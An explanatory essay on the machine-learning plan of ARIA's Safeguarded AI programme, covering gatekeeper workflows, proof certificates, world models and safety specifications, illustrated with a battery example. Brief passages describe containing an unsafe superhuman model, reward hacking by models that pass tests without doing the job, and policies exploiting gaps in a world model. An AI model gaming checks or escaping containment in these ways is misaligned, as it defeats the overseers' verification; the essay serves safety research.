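# The machine-learning plan in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and why it was cancelled

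## What the programme wanted from machine learning

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds research and development. Its second programme, Safeguarded AI, aimed to build AI systems that can run critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, with a mathematical guarantee of safety. ARIA committed £59 million to the programme over four years (*Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024).

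David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer, wrote the programme's founding document and was its first Programme Director. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who won the 2018 Turing Award, joined as Scientific Director in August 2024. He was already looking for efficient ways to give high assurance that an AI system won't take harmful actions, and ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) describes that research as closely matching the programme.

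ARIA divided the work into three strands, which it called Technical Areas. The tooling strand (at first "Scaffolding") would build a modelling language and the software around it. The machine-learning strand would adapt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, to do the hard mathematical work in that language. The applications strand would apply the results in industry. ARIA planned to give the whole machine-learning strand to one non-profit, in a single award of £18 million, but cancelled the selection in 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected frontier models to gain many of the same capabilities without the award, because their time horizons had exceeded his expectations. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success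 rate.

### Why testing was not enough

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which ARIA calls the programme thesis, begins its case for the programme by criticising the two usual ways of checking a frontier model before release. In an evaluation, the developer puts a finite set of questions to the model, samples its answers, estimates how often they are unsafe, and releases the model if the rate is below some threshold. One unsafe answer is enough to reveal a problem, but finding none is weak evidence of safety, because users will think of prompts outside the set. They will also build the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, which multiplies the untested situations. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can, but they can't try everything either, and their time is expensive.

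Dalrymple wanted a different kind of claim: for *every* starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the probability that the system's behaviour turns unsafe is at most p. No amount of sampling can establish this. It requires a proof, which in turn requires definitions of the starting conditions, how the world responds to the system's actions, and what "unsafe" means. Dalrymple acknowledged that most people thought this standard either impossible or too slow and costly to be worth it, and he gave this as the reason so little research went into it.

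### The gatekeeper workflow

He proposed the gatekeeper, a workflow that lets an AI system act only if there is adequate evidence that its behaviour meets a safety specification. One of his candidate applications was balancing an electricity grid, which ARIA said cost £7 billion in Britain in 2022/3.

Grid engineers start by writing a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the part of the world in which the system will act. It covers demand, generators, lines and weather, and how uncertain each is. People must be able to read and audit it. AI assistants draft much of it. In Dalrymple's diagram of the workflow, one assistant talks with scientists, another works from published papers and a third works from data. Each proposes changes to a shared repository, where humans review every change as programmers review code.

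The engineers and their assistants also write the safety specification, a formal statement of what must not happen, usually with a limit on its probability. Dalrymple's own example amounts to this:

P(someone comes to harm when the AI controller acts, and would not have if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The probability is taken over everything the engineers don't know. Outcomes with and without the controller are compared under the same conditions, such as the same storm and the same broken transformer. A blackout that would have happened without the controller therefore doesn't count against it, even if a better controller would have prevented the blackout. Failing to prevent it is a matter of performance, for which the engineers need a separate definition of success.

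Next, a much stronger model inside a secure environment has to produce a policy and a proof certificate. The policy is the rule by which the controller chooses its actions, usually a trained neural network. The certificate is evidence that the policy satisfies the specification in the world model, and a small, trusted program can check it without trusting whoever produced it. If the program accepts the certificate, the policy is deployed to run the grid, while the strong model stays in the secure environment. If the program rejects the certificate, it returns a counterexample or an informative error message, and the model tries again.

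Dalrymple wanted the drafting assistants to be roughly human-level, while the model that searches for policies and proofs could be strongly superhuman. ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), described this second model as unsafe to deploy directly but usable if "securely boxed". A further *Safeguarded AI* call (2025), from June, described a secure production facility that keeps frontier AI contained and produces narrower applications with guarantees.

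### Why the trust sat with the checker

The scheme does not require anyone to trust the strong model. Dalrymple borrowed an older idea from computer science, the certifying algorithm, which returns its answer with enough extra information for a second, much simpler algorithm to confirm that the answer is right. For example, finding two large primes that multiply to a given number can be too hard for a supercomputer, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, wherever the pair came from. The checker in the gatekeeper works like the multiplication, rejecting a false certificate however capable the model that produced it. The checker should be simple enough for people to understand and verify formally, so the model that searches for proofs can be a black box.

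Proofs also have an advantage during training. Code can pass tests by being right only on those tests, so a model in training can learn to score well without doing the job, which is known as reward hacking. A proof has to cover all cases, so feedback from a trusted checker is much harder to game, as Dalrymple told ARIA in 2025.

This protection depends on the world model, because a certificate is a theorem about the model and not directly about the grid. If the engineers left out a way for transformers to fail, the theorem would still hold, but the power could still go out. A very capable search might even be more likely to find such gaps, since a policy that exploits one satisfies the specification on paper. This is presumably why Dalrymple wanted only human-level assistants to work on the world model, where human review is the last safeguard. He also planned monitoring during operation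 to detect when incoming data stop matching the model. The specification can also be at fault. A method for building AI that certifiably obeys any specification will also produce AI that obeys one written without input from the people it affects, which Dalrymple called a substantial risk.

### The objection about cost

Dalrymple aimed each strand at a particular objection. The tooling strand was meant to answer the objection that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. The applications strand was meant to answer the objection that the economy would adopt mainstream AI even if provably safe systems existed. The machine-learning strand had to answer the objection that, even with a good specification, training an AI system to provably satisfy it would not be economically competitive.

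It is reasonable to worry that requiring proof reduces performance, because a developer who requires it must give up any policy that works well but is too hard to prove safe, and must also run the proof search. Dalrymple proposed to address this with a demonstration. The strand would train a controller for some complex and important system, give it verifiable limits on the probability of harm, and show that it beat controllers without certificates on both performance and resilience. ARIA later gave language-model agents that act, look at the result and act again as an example of the competition. Because the demonstration would take place in simulation, it could settle whether provable safety reduces performance, but not whether anyone would buy it.

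Dalrymple's larger strategic argument set a lower bar. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, he reasoned that rival AI developers could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside workflows of this kind if the research took under 15 years and returned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would be worth. A chart in version 1.2 of his *Safeguarded AI* (2024) puts the perception at the time at 30 years and 3%, and the perception after a successful programme at 13 years and 6%. The numbers are illustrative, but they explain why one good demonstration seemed so valuable to him as a way to change expectations.

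### Four tasks

Most of the strand's work was elicitation, which means getting a frontier model to do a task reliably through prompting, tools or further training. The plan relied mainly on fine-tuning, in which the award-holder would train copies of a frontier model further, each for a narrower task. ARIA set four objectives, lettered (a) to (d).

Objective (a), world modelling, covered the drafting assistants. They were meant to translate between ordinary language and the formal modelling language, pull physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, extract equations from scientific papers, and help experts write specifications. The resulting model had to agree with current science. It also had to predict the effects of interventions, because a controller intervenes constantly.

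Objective (b), coherent reasoning, is about getting answers from the world model once it exists. Using a realistic world model involves probability questions that no computer can answer exactly in reasonable time. ARIA named two ways around this. One is amortised inference, in which developers train a neural network once so that it can then give quick, approximate answers to many such questions. The other is to have a network supply good guesses to a conventional search algorithm that would be far too slow without them. Unlike simply asking a language model, both methods build explicit consistency requirements into the reasoning.

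Objective (c), safety verification, is to check whether a given action or plan meets the specification. The system should put an upper bound on the probability of a violation and reject the action or plan if that bound exceeds a threshold.

Objective (d), policy training, produces the controller, which should perform well in typical situations and carry a safety guarantee over a finite period. The controller also needs a backup policy that takes over when the main one cannot be shown to be safe. The backup trades performance for stronger guarantees across a wider range of conditions.

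ARIA warned applicants not to tackle the four objectives in isolation or in sequence, because they depend on one another. For example, checking a world model for contradictions may require the reasoning tools from objective (b). Verification uses both the world model and the reasoning tools. Policy training can use the verifier from the start, by ruling out actions it would reject or by training on cases where a policy failed. A world model that is too complex to reason about is no use for the other three objectives, however accurate it is.

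### How the strand changed during 2024

Dalrymple published version 1.0 of this first thesis in February 2024 and revised it twice. The only change he listed as already made in version 1.1 was to the order of the funding calls, so that version's four formal subareas were probably in version 1.0 too. He substantially rewrote the thesis in version 1.2, although the number on its cover is still 1.1.

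| Version 1.1 | Version 1.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| TA2.1 World-modelling | TA2(a) World-modelling | Adds translation to and from ordinary language |
| No counterpart | TA2(b) Coherent reasoning | New objective |
| TA2.2 Proof search | TA2(c) Safety guarantee (later "safety verification") | Proof certificates become one of several routes |
| TA2.3 Training for certifiable ML | TA2(d) Policy training | The backup policy moves from a footnote into the objective |
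| TA2.4 Sociotechnical gate | TA1.4 Sociotechnical integration | Moves to the tooling strand |

Dalrymple explained that he had removed the subareas because he expected to fund the strand as one award. Version 1.1 had already described one large effort within a single institution, but removing the subareas let the recipient divide the work as it saw fit. In 2025 ARIA asked applicants to propose their own split of money, computing power and staff across the four objectives.

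The sociotechnical work concerns who decides what risk is acceptable and whether a system should go into use. Dalrymple moved it because he wanted several academic groups to do it openly, whereas the machine-learning organisation would be a single, secretive group. The move also made the people examining the organisation's decisions more independent of it. By April 2025 ARIA expected the sociotechnical teams to red-team the organisation's process for approving releases.

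The most consequential revision changed what counts as a guarantee. Version 1.1 requires sound upper bounds. If the checker accepts a certificate for "at most 1 in 10,000", the true probability in the world model is no higher than that. Version 1.2 also allows estimates that are correct only in the limit. Such an estimate approaches the true value as the computation grows, but it may be too low when the computation stops, and the guarantee puts no limit on how much. Dalrymple allowed these estimates on the condition that the system also search adversarially for the worst case among the things to which the world model assigns no probabilities. As a middle option, he allowed estimates with practical limits on their error after a finite amount of computation.

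He admitted that he was not sure AI systems could find enough real proofs, so he wanted a second route open in parallel. The second route changes what the checker does. A certificate may now be the record of a randomised calculation, and checking it means confirming that the random numbers came from a verifiable public source and that the steps are valid. This shows that the calculation was carried out as recorded, but not that it ran long enough for its answer to be close to the truth, which weakens the argument for trusting a small checker. The thesis's subtitle also changed, from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "constructing safety by design", although its opening pages still describe a gatekeeper that relies on proof certificates.

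In the theses and calls of 2024 and 2025, "TA2" (Technical Area 2) means machine learning, but ARIA's current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, uses it for cybersecurity applications. The numbering changed in May 2026 with the programme's second thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, by Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as Programme Director. The thesis kept tooling as Technical Area 1 and changed applications from Technical Area 3 to Technical Area 2.

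## Drafting a world model and a safety specification with AI

Objective (a) starts from what the operator of a power grid or a factory already has: spreadsheets of equipment ratings, engineering drawings, charts in old reports, scientific papers, logs of measurements, and engineers' unwritten knowledge. It should produce a world model and a safety specification, both in the tooling strand's formal language. Dalrymple proposed fine-tuning roughly human-level pre-trained models for the jobs this requires. He listed the jobs in no particular order, but they can be arranged as a five-step procedure.

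1. Extract the parameters and equations. Models fine-tuned for this would read a battery's capacity and charging rate off a data sheet or drawing, and perhaps take an equation for how it ages from a scientific paper.
2. Propose a structure. A further model would suggest how to fit the extracted data into a composition of probabilistic models, such as a model of the weather that feeds a model of the battery. Dalrymple cited work by Lionel Wong and colleagues on turning ordinary language into probabilistic programs, which make random choices so that one can ask how likely each outcome is. Where no paper offers a model, the assistant would conjecture one from data alone. When Dalrymple revised the thesis, he made this "a distribution over" models, meaning several candidates with a probability for each.
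3. Clean the data. If one row of a spreadsheet gives a battery's capacity as 100 and the next gives 100,000, someone probably mixed up kilowatt-hours and watt-hours. The assistant would estimate which reading is more plausible and propose a patch.
4. Update on measurements. As readings arrive from the running system, the assistant would help to shift probability towards the parameter values that predicted them best. Exact updating is usually too slow, so Dalrymple suggested networks trained to approximate it.
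5. Review each component. The assistant would take part in structured threads of comments about a single part of the model. The other participants could be engineers or further AI assistants.

Some of these steps are much easier to check than others. Anyone can compare an extracted number with its source spreadsheet, but no document lists what a proposed structure leaves out, so the reviewers in the fifth step have to notice omissions themselves. Dalrymple wanted translation in both directions for the same reason. An engineer who can't read the formal language needs an accurate translation into ordinary words before approving anything written in it.

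### How much of the model people would have to check

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) rated ways of building world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and at level 1 the developer uses a trained simulator that nobody can look inside. At level 5 the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary. Dalrymple set objective (a) at levels 2 to 4, which he wrote as W2 to W4.

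At W2, a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, which predict what happens both with and without intervention. People test the system by checking whether it assigns enough probability to models that humans have already written, for example in the scientific literature. At W3, machine learning may help to write the model, but human experts audit all of it. At W4, the model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law. The simplified model then allows everything that physics allows the real system to do, so a safety proof about the model also holds for the real system.

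For a battery, W2 would mean checking that the learned system assigns reasonable probability to the standard published battery models, and relying on the system for everything else. W3 would mean that an engineer reads every line of the one model in use. The gatekeeper workflow, in which humans review every change, matches W3. By including W2, Dalrymple allowed for weaker review than the workflow suggests, although ARIA asked in April 2025 for a model that people can at least audit.

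Dalrymple and colleagues expected that language models writing probabilistic programs could reach W2, W3 or possibly W4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. They thought predictive accuracy would be the main difficulty. W4 is very ambitious because the computations are enormous and some safety questions can't be answered from physics alone. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws.

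One system can also mix the levels, with strict models for engineered parts and looser ones for people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate. They suggested listing what each person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check the specification against every possibility listed. This keeps the model readable but makes the specification harder to satisfy, because the controller has to be safe even against behaviour that hardly ever occurs.

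### A battery that must not run empty

An invented battery is small enough to show what an AI draft can get wrong. It has levels from 0 to 10 and starts at 5. Each hour it rises one level with probability 0.8 and otherwise falls one. When it is full, a rise leaves it at 10. The safety specification is:

P(the battery reaches level 0 at any time in the first 24 hours) ≤ 0.1%

A short program can follow all eleven levels hour by hour and calculate the probability exactly. It is 0.0972%, so the battery narrowly meets the specification. A real grid model would have far too many states for this method, and producing a proof of the claim is a separate task.

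Suppose an AI assistant drafts this model and specification from a data sheet, a chart and a log of hourly readings. All of the following drafts would run without an error message.

| Error in the draft | Result from the draft | Correct result | Review question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capacity limit, so the level can rise past 10 | 0.0971% over 24 hours; below 0.1% over a year | 0.0972% over 24 hours; about 0.47% over a year | What happens in a good hour when the battery is already full? |
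| Bad hours treated as independent when they come in clusters | 0.03% for five bad hours at the start | 2.6% for five bad hours at the start | After one bad hour, is another more likely than usual? |
| Chance of a good hour read off the chart as 0.80 when it is 0.79 | 0.097% | 0.13% | Where does this figure come from, and how uncertain is it? |
| Specification checks only the level at hour 24 | About 0.0003% | 0.0972% | If the battery runs empty at noon and recovers by midnight, has it failed? |

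Leaving out the capacity limit barely changes the result for one day, because a battery that starts half full and fills up rarely has time to fall ten levels before the day ends. The error is much larger over longer periods. Without a limit, the modelled battery stores the surplus from every good hour and drifts further from empty, so its probability of ever running out stays below 0.1%. The real battery can't store surplus once it is full, so it is never more than ten bad hours from empty. An engineer could reasonably approve the draft for one-day forecasts, but a colleague who later reused the component from the shared repository for a yearly forecast would get a badly wrong answer.

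The clustering error is worse, and it doesn't show up in the average. Suppose that a bad hour follows another bad hour 60% of the time but follows a good hour only 10% of the time. Overall, 20% of hours are still bad, as in the draft. If hours were independent, the chance that the first five are all bad would be 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. With clustering it is 0.2 × 0.6⁴, or 2.6%, which is 26 times the whole allowance before counting any other way of running empty. The reviewer can check the log for clustering, because if hours were independent, about one bad hour in five would be followed by another.

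However, the reviewer could not find the error in the specification by consulting logs or a textbook. Checking the battery only at hour 24 makes it look about 300 times safer, because a battery that ran empty at noon has usually recharged by midnight. Whether the noon failure matters depends on what the battery is for, so the reviewer has to ask someone who relies on it.

Even after good questions, the model may be wrong in a way nobody thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues gave a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved to hold in the model for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the battery, a 0.1% chance of model error each hour adds up to 2.4% over 24 hours, far above the 0.1% limit. To keep model error's contribution to 0.1%, ε would have to be about 0.004% an hour. It is hard to see how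 a review of the draft could justify a figure that small.

The formula was part of their reply to critics who think the world is too complex to model well enough. They also argued that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't show that the kind of model the programme needs is possible, because the dangerous system could make its predictions with a network that nobody can read. They also replied that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make a limit of 1 in 1,000 believable when the chance that the assumptions are wrong is higher than that.

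### Harm compared with doing nothing

The battery's specification sets an absolute limit on one event, and there isn't yet a controller that could cause it. Dalrymple's harm specification limits only the harm that a controller adds compared with doing nothing. To evaluate it, the engineers would run the world model twice under each setting of the unknowns, such as the weather and equipment faults. The first run would use the controller, and the second would use a stand-in called DoNothing. The full formula appears in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024), an earlier version of the first thesis. Under this formula, a setting counts against the controller if at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second.

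The formula requires the same person v in both runs, so benefits to one person can't offset harm to another. If the controller cuts power to one hospital to save ten, and the first would have kept its power with DoNothing, the setting counts as harm. One such person is also enough to satisfy the formula, so a setting in which one person is hurt counts as much as one in which a million are. The limit therefore restricts how often harm happens, but not its scale. A grid operator would presumably want separate, stricter limits for larger accidents.

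The definition of DoNothing matters even more. On a grid that people balance all day, it could mean that human operators carry on as before or that nobody balances the grid. If nobody does, the grid would soon fail in the comparison run and harm nearly everyone, so even a very bad controller could pass. An AI assistant could draft a valid specification with either meaning, so a reviewer should check who is running the grid in the comparison.

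*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes another definition of harm. It assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility for what people can normally expect. An action causes harm if its outcome falls below the default and some other action would have led to a better one. This definition and Dalrymple's formula disagree about omissions. Suppose a controller leaves a reserve generator off and a blackout follows that would also have happened with DoNothing. The controller did no harm by Dalrymple's formula. It did cause harm by the paper's definition if the default is that the lights stay on, because starting the generator would have prevented the blackout. The definition's proponents called it only a starting point, and specifying the utilities for a complex world model would be a large task. In the second thesis, Ammann kept the comparison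 with doing nothing as her example of a specification.

### Well-formed drafts and faithful drafts

A formal draft is well formed if the software can process it, meaning that every symbol is defined, the units match and the probabilities add up to one. It is faithful if it also means what the expert meant. All four mistaken battery drafts are well formed, so a model trained to produce well-formed output could score highly on objective (a) and still be dangerous to rely on.

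Translating a draft into ordinary language and back doesn't reveal what the draft leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed favouring models that can be translated this way with little error, mainly so that people can inspect them. But a battery model without a capacity limit would be translated perfectly, because the English version would leave out the limit too. An engineer has to read the English version and notice the omission. In 2025, ARIA left the choice of test to applicants, asking them to propose a quantitative measure for each objective and to find out first how well off-the-shelf tools scored on it.

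Software researchers face the same problem when an AI system writes a program's specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) surveys their experiments. Lahiri works at Microsoft Research and co-authored the main experiments he describes, so this is a proponent's account. All the evidence comes from software, where checking is easier than it would be for a power grid because researchers can run a program thousands of times and compare its output with known answers.

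3DGen, a system from 2025, comes closest to drafting a formal model from documents. Several AI agents translate the prose standards that define network data formats into a specialised formal language, then revise the draft using feedback from automatically generated tests. A verified compiler turns the resulting description into a parser, the part of a program that reads incoming data. The researchers produced parsers for 20 standard formats, including some from the protocols that look up internet addresses and encrypt web traffic. The compiler's proof guarantees that the parser handles memory safely and matches the formal description, but only the tests check whether that description matches the prose standard.

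Other recent results show that AI systems can now write a good deal in formal languages. In a 2025 experiment, ClassInvGen wrote invariants for C++ data structures, properties that must stay true however a program uses the structure. It did better than both a directly prompted language model and Daikon, a 1999 tool that infers such properties from program runs. VeriStruct (2026) worked on whole modules in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules. This is impressive as formal work but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a successful proof shows that the code meets its specification, and undemanding specifications are the easiest to meet.

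A 2024 experiment tested more directly whether AI-written specifications are useful. Language models read plain-language descriptions of what functions in large Java projects should do, then wrote postconditions, which are checks on a function's output that should hold for any input. The researchers ran these checks on versions of the code with known real bugs. The checks caught one bug in eight, including some that Daikon had missed. GPT-4 wrote better postconditions than GPT-3.5 or CodeLlama. Much stronger models exist now, so a current model would probably catch more.

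To measure faithfulness before any code exists, Lahiri tests a specification on examples. He calls it sound if it accepts every correct pair of input and output. ("Sound" has a different meaning in the first thesis, where it describes upper bounds.) He then makes the outputs wrong and measures the share that the specification rejects. The larger the share, the more complete the specification. Both measures depend on the examples. A specification can accept a handful of correct pairs and still reject valid behaviour elsewhere, and the deliberate errors should resemble real mistakes by people or AI systems.

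Lahiri's best example is a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that every element of the result appear in both lists and that no element appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the automated test showed that an empty result satisfies it for any pair of lists, because nothing requires the shared elements to be included. Across the evaluation, the automated measures identified three specifications that the reviewers had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent. Lahiri concludes that automated measures can do as well as experts or better. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few corrections, but the example does show that experts can miss a large gap in a two-line specification.

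The same test would catch the battery specification that looks only at hour 24. If the engineers take a day on which the battery never drops below level 3 and change it so that the level touches 0 at noon and recovers, the faulty specification still accepts the day. To know that this is a mistake, the engineers again have to ask a person whether the altered day counts as a failure.

### Whether specification is now the harder half

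Ammann argued in 2026 that as proof search improves, the trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The checker catches mistakes in a proof but not in the specification, because it has nothing to compare the specification with. Lahiri makes the same argument about software, where only the user can say whether a specification is right.

Small errors in a specification also have worse consequences when the AI system is more capable. When something like harm is hard to define, engineers often use a measurable substitute that normally correlates with it. Dalrymple and colleagues warned that this correlation can break down once a system optimises for the substitute, and a strong optimiser will search far more widely than a weak one. A specification for a strong optimiser may therefore need to be very accurate.

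How hard it is to write a specification depends on the task. Dalrymple and colleagues rated specifications from 0 to 7, and the battery's would be at level 3, a handwritten condition on a limited property that is fairly easy to express. Engineers routinely write such conditions for automatic controllers, such as a limit on the probability that a robot collides with something. At level 4, the top of the specification is written in logic, but neural networks define some human concepts. For instance, a network might determine who counts as "harmed", and nobody could fully audit that definition. At level 5, AI systems write the components and people audit each of them, which is closest to objective (a). A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify than any controller, because almost any fact about the world could make a piece of advice harmful.

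One reply from Dalrymple and colleagues was that the difficulty isn't unique to this approach, because most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is fair, but it doesn't make the work any easier. A more useful reply is that engineers can sometimes specify the whole system when they can't specify its parts. For example, they can state formally that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can say exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image.

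Their most important reply was that AI can help with specifications too. It can suggest new ones, criticise drafts, and find cases where two candidates give different verdicts. Lahiri reports experimental support for the last idea. In TiCoder, which he and his colleagues developed, a language model writes several versions of a program from the same request. TiCoder then looks for inputs on which the versions give different results, and the user indicates which result is right. For the request to find the elements two lists share, it might show the user the inputs [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] with the output [2,2]. If the user rejects that output, TiCoder discards every version that keeps duplicates. In a 2024 study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it.

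This is a small study on benchmark problems, but the gain is large. In the battery example, if one draft has a capacity limit and another doesn't, they will disagree when the battery is full in a good hour. That disagreement gives the assistant the right review question, even if it has no insight into batteries. It would find the question about noon in the same way. In 2026 Ammann assigned the tooling strand to surface such cases.

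But the comparison only turns up questions on which the drafts differ. If every draft makes the common simplification of treating bad hours as independent, the assistant won't ask whether they cluster. Using several AI systems from different developers might help a little, although they are trained on much the same textbooks. Checking the drafts against the log would help more. The method is also hard to scale, because producing many plausible versions of a long program takes a lot of computation, and a grid model would be longer still.

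The people answering would also have a harder job than TiCoder's users. A developer can quickly see what a function should return for two short lists. Grid engineers could say just as quickly what a full battery does in a good hour, but they couldn't decide by comparing drafts whether a 0.1% daily risk of running empty is acceptable, because that depends on who loses power when the battery runs out.

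## Drawing conclusions from a world model by learned inference

Once the engineers have approved a world model, they need answers from it, such as the probability that the battery runs empty today. Getting those answers is objective (b). In the battery example, the chance of a rise in any hour was exactly 0.8, but in practice someone would have to estimate it from a log.

Suppose the log covers 100 hours and the battery rose in 80 of them. If the engineers treat every rise probability as equally plausible beforehand (a uniform prior), Bayes' rule gives an exact distribution over the rise probability, called the posterior. There is a 95% probability that the value lies between about 0.71 and 0.87. The risk of running empty within 24 hours is 1.1% at 0.71 and 0.007% at 0.87, and it averages about 0.21% over the whole posterior. The battery narrowly met its 0.1% limit when the engineers treated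 0.8 as certain, but its risk is about twice that limit once they allow for how little data they have.

A short program can do this calculation for one battery with 11 levels. Twenty batteries that affect one another have 11²⁰ combined states, or about 7 × 10²⁰, and including weather and power lines would add more. ARIA therefore wanted to use neural networks either to approximate the calculation (amortised inference) or to guide an exact search through the possibilities.

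### What "coherent" means

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. The probabilities of exclusive outcomes must then add up to the probability that one of them happens. The answer to a question also mustn't depend on how someone splits it into cases, which is the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), summed over every case z

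In the battery example, X is the battery running empty, and the cases are the possible values of the rise probability. Suppose an AI system puts the risk at 0.1% when asked directly, but its answers for the separate cases average 0.21%. The engineers wouldn't know which figure to compare with the limit.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. In the paper's example, a language model gave a 0.4000 probability that a share's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 for the neighbouring range, and 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. The probabilities for the two separate ranges add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a bet on each range and sells a third of a bet on the combination gains 0.011 whatever the share does. A forecaster can be coherent without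 being accurate, for example by being certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

Ordinary chatbot training doesn't enforce coherence, because each answer is a separate piece of text. It's also unclear which number counts as a language model's probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that the option with the most probable first token (a word or part of one) may not be the answer the model would write, and that the model splits probability between different wordings of the same answer. Amortised inference avoids the problem by having the network output a whole distribution, from which ordinary arithmetic gives every other probability.

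### Training a network to approximate the posterior

For the battery, the training would go like this:

1. Draw a rise probability at random from the prior.
2. Run the world model for 100 hours with that value and keep the log.
3. Give the network only the log. It returns a density q over the possible rise probabilities.
4. Adjust the network to reduce −log q(true value), then repeat with a new draw.

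The average of this loss over many simulations is lowest when q is the exact posterior, so the network can learn the posterior without anyone calculating it. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes a common design in which two networks are trained together. One compresses logs of any length into a summary, and the other turns the summary into a distribution. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) uses a normalising flow for the second network, which learns a reversible transformation between the posterior and a simple bell curve. This lets the network represent posteriors that are lopsided or have several peaks.

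After training, the engineers feed in the real log. *BayesFlow* (Radev, 2023) reports that the answer typically takes well under a second, so over many uses the time saved soon exceeds the time spent on training, which is what "amortised" refers to. Statisticians already have mature software for this, and the latest version, described in *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), can also handle multilevel models.

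A trained network normally works for only one world model, which is a problem when engineers keep editing theirs. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) addresses this by giving the network a description of the model along with the data. The same network can then handle different priors, numbers of unknowns and amounts of data. On synthetic and real data, it gave competitive approximations with much less computation than NUTS, a standard sampling method. But its output is always a Gaussian, or bell curve, which can't represent two rival explanations and may be inaccurate in the tails, where rare failures usually come from.

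Sometimes the unknown is a structure, such as which of many possible battery models produced the log. Generative flow networks, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, suit this kind of question. The network builds a candidate step by step. One step might set whether there is a capacity limit, and the next whether bad hours cluster. Each finished candidate's score is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the log under that candidate. Suppose three candidates score 6, 3 and 1. A flow network should return them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, in line with the posterior, whereas an ordinary optimiser would return the first one every time.

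In the simplest case, where only one sequence of steps leads to each candidate, training aims to satisfy this equation for all of them:

Z × P(the steps that build the candidate) = score of the candidate

Z is a number that the network learns, and the loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. In the example, Z settles at 10, the sum of all the scores. A grid would have far too many candidates to compute that sum directly, so the network learns Z instead. However, the equation is tested only on candidates built during training. If the right model is never among them, the loss can be low while the answer is badly wrong.

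### Guiding an exact search

Dalrymple's other route keeps a conventional algorithm and uses the network only to guide its choices. He had in mind algorithms for NP-complete problems, where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but no known method always finds one quickly. A solver makes a choice, works out the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a dead end. The order of the choices can make the difference between finishing in a second and never finishing, so a network trained on earlier problems suggests what to try next.

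Over a day, the battery's level can rise and fall in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible sequences. If a sequence starts with five falls in a row, the battery is already empty, so the solver can count all 524,288 ways of continuing the day as failures at once. Their combined probability is 0.032%. The five ways of running empty in exactly seven hours add another 0.026%. These six branches account for more than half of the total risk of 0.0972%. The solver can also dismiss any branch in which the battery has more levels left than there are hours left in the day. At any point, the total probability of the failures counted so far is a lower limit on the risk, and the true risk can exceed it by at most the total probability of the branches not yet settled.

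If the network guides the solver badly, the search takes longer, but these limits remain correct because the solver does the counting, whereas a bad network in amortised inference gives a wrong answer. On a large model, however, exact search may run out of time while the limits are still too far apart to be useful. Calculating a probability is also usually harder than finding one failure, because the solver has to account for every failure.

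### What a fixed amount of computing can guarantee

Engineers could also estimate the risk by simulation. With the rise probability fixed at 0.8, a million simulated days would produce about 1,000 failures. Random variation in a count of that size leaves a 95% margin of about 6%, so the estimated risk would be between 0.091% and 0.103%. That range is too wide to show whether the battery meets a limit of 0.1%. It would take about five million days to shrink the margin to the size of the gap between the estimate and the limit. But the engineers can calculate the margin for any number of days, because the simulated days are independent.

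Many methods for approximating a posterior offer weaker guarantees. A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, such as NUTS, moves step by step through the possible values, and the distribution of the values it visits approaches the posterior as the run gets longer. For most realistic models, nobody can say in advance how long the run must be. Running an amortised network for longer on a question doesn't improve its answer. Engineers can correct the answer with importance sampling, an optional step in Ko and Domke's method. They draw values from the network's distribution and give more weight to values that the network gave too little probability. The weighted average approaches the right answer as the number of draws grows, provided the network gives some probability to every possible value.

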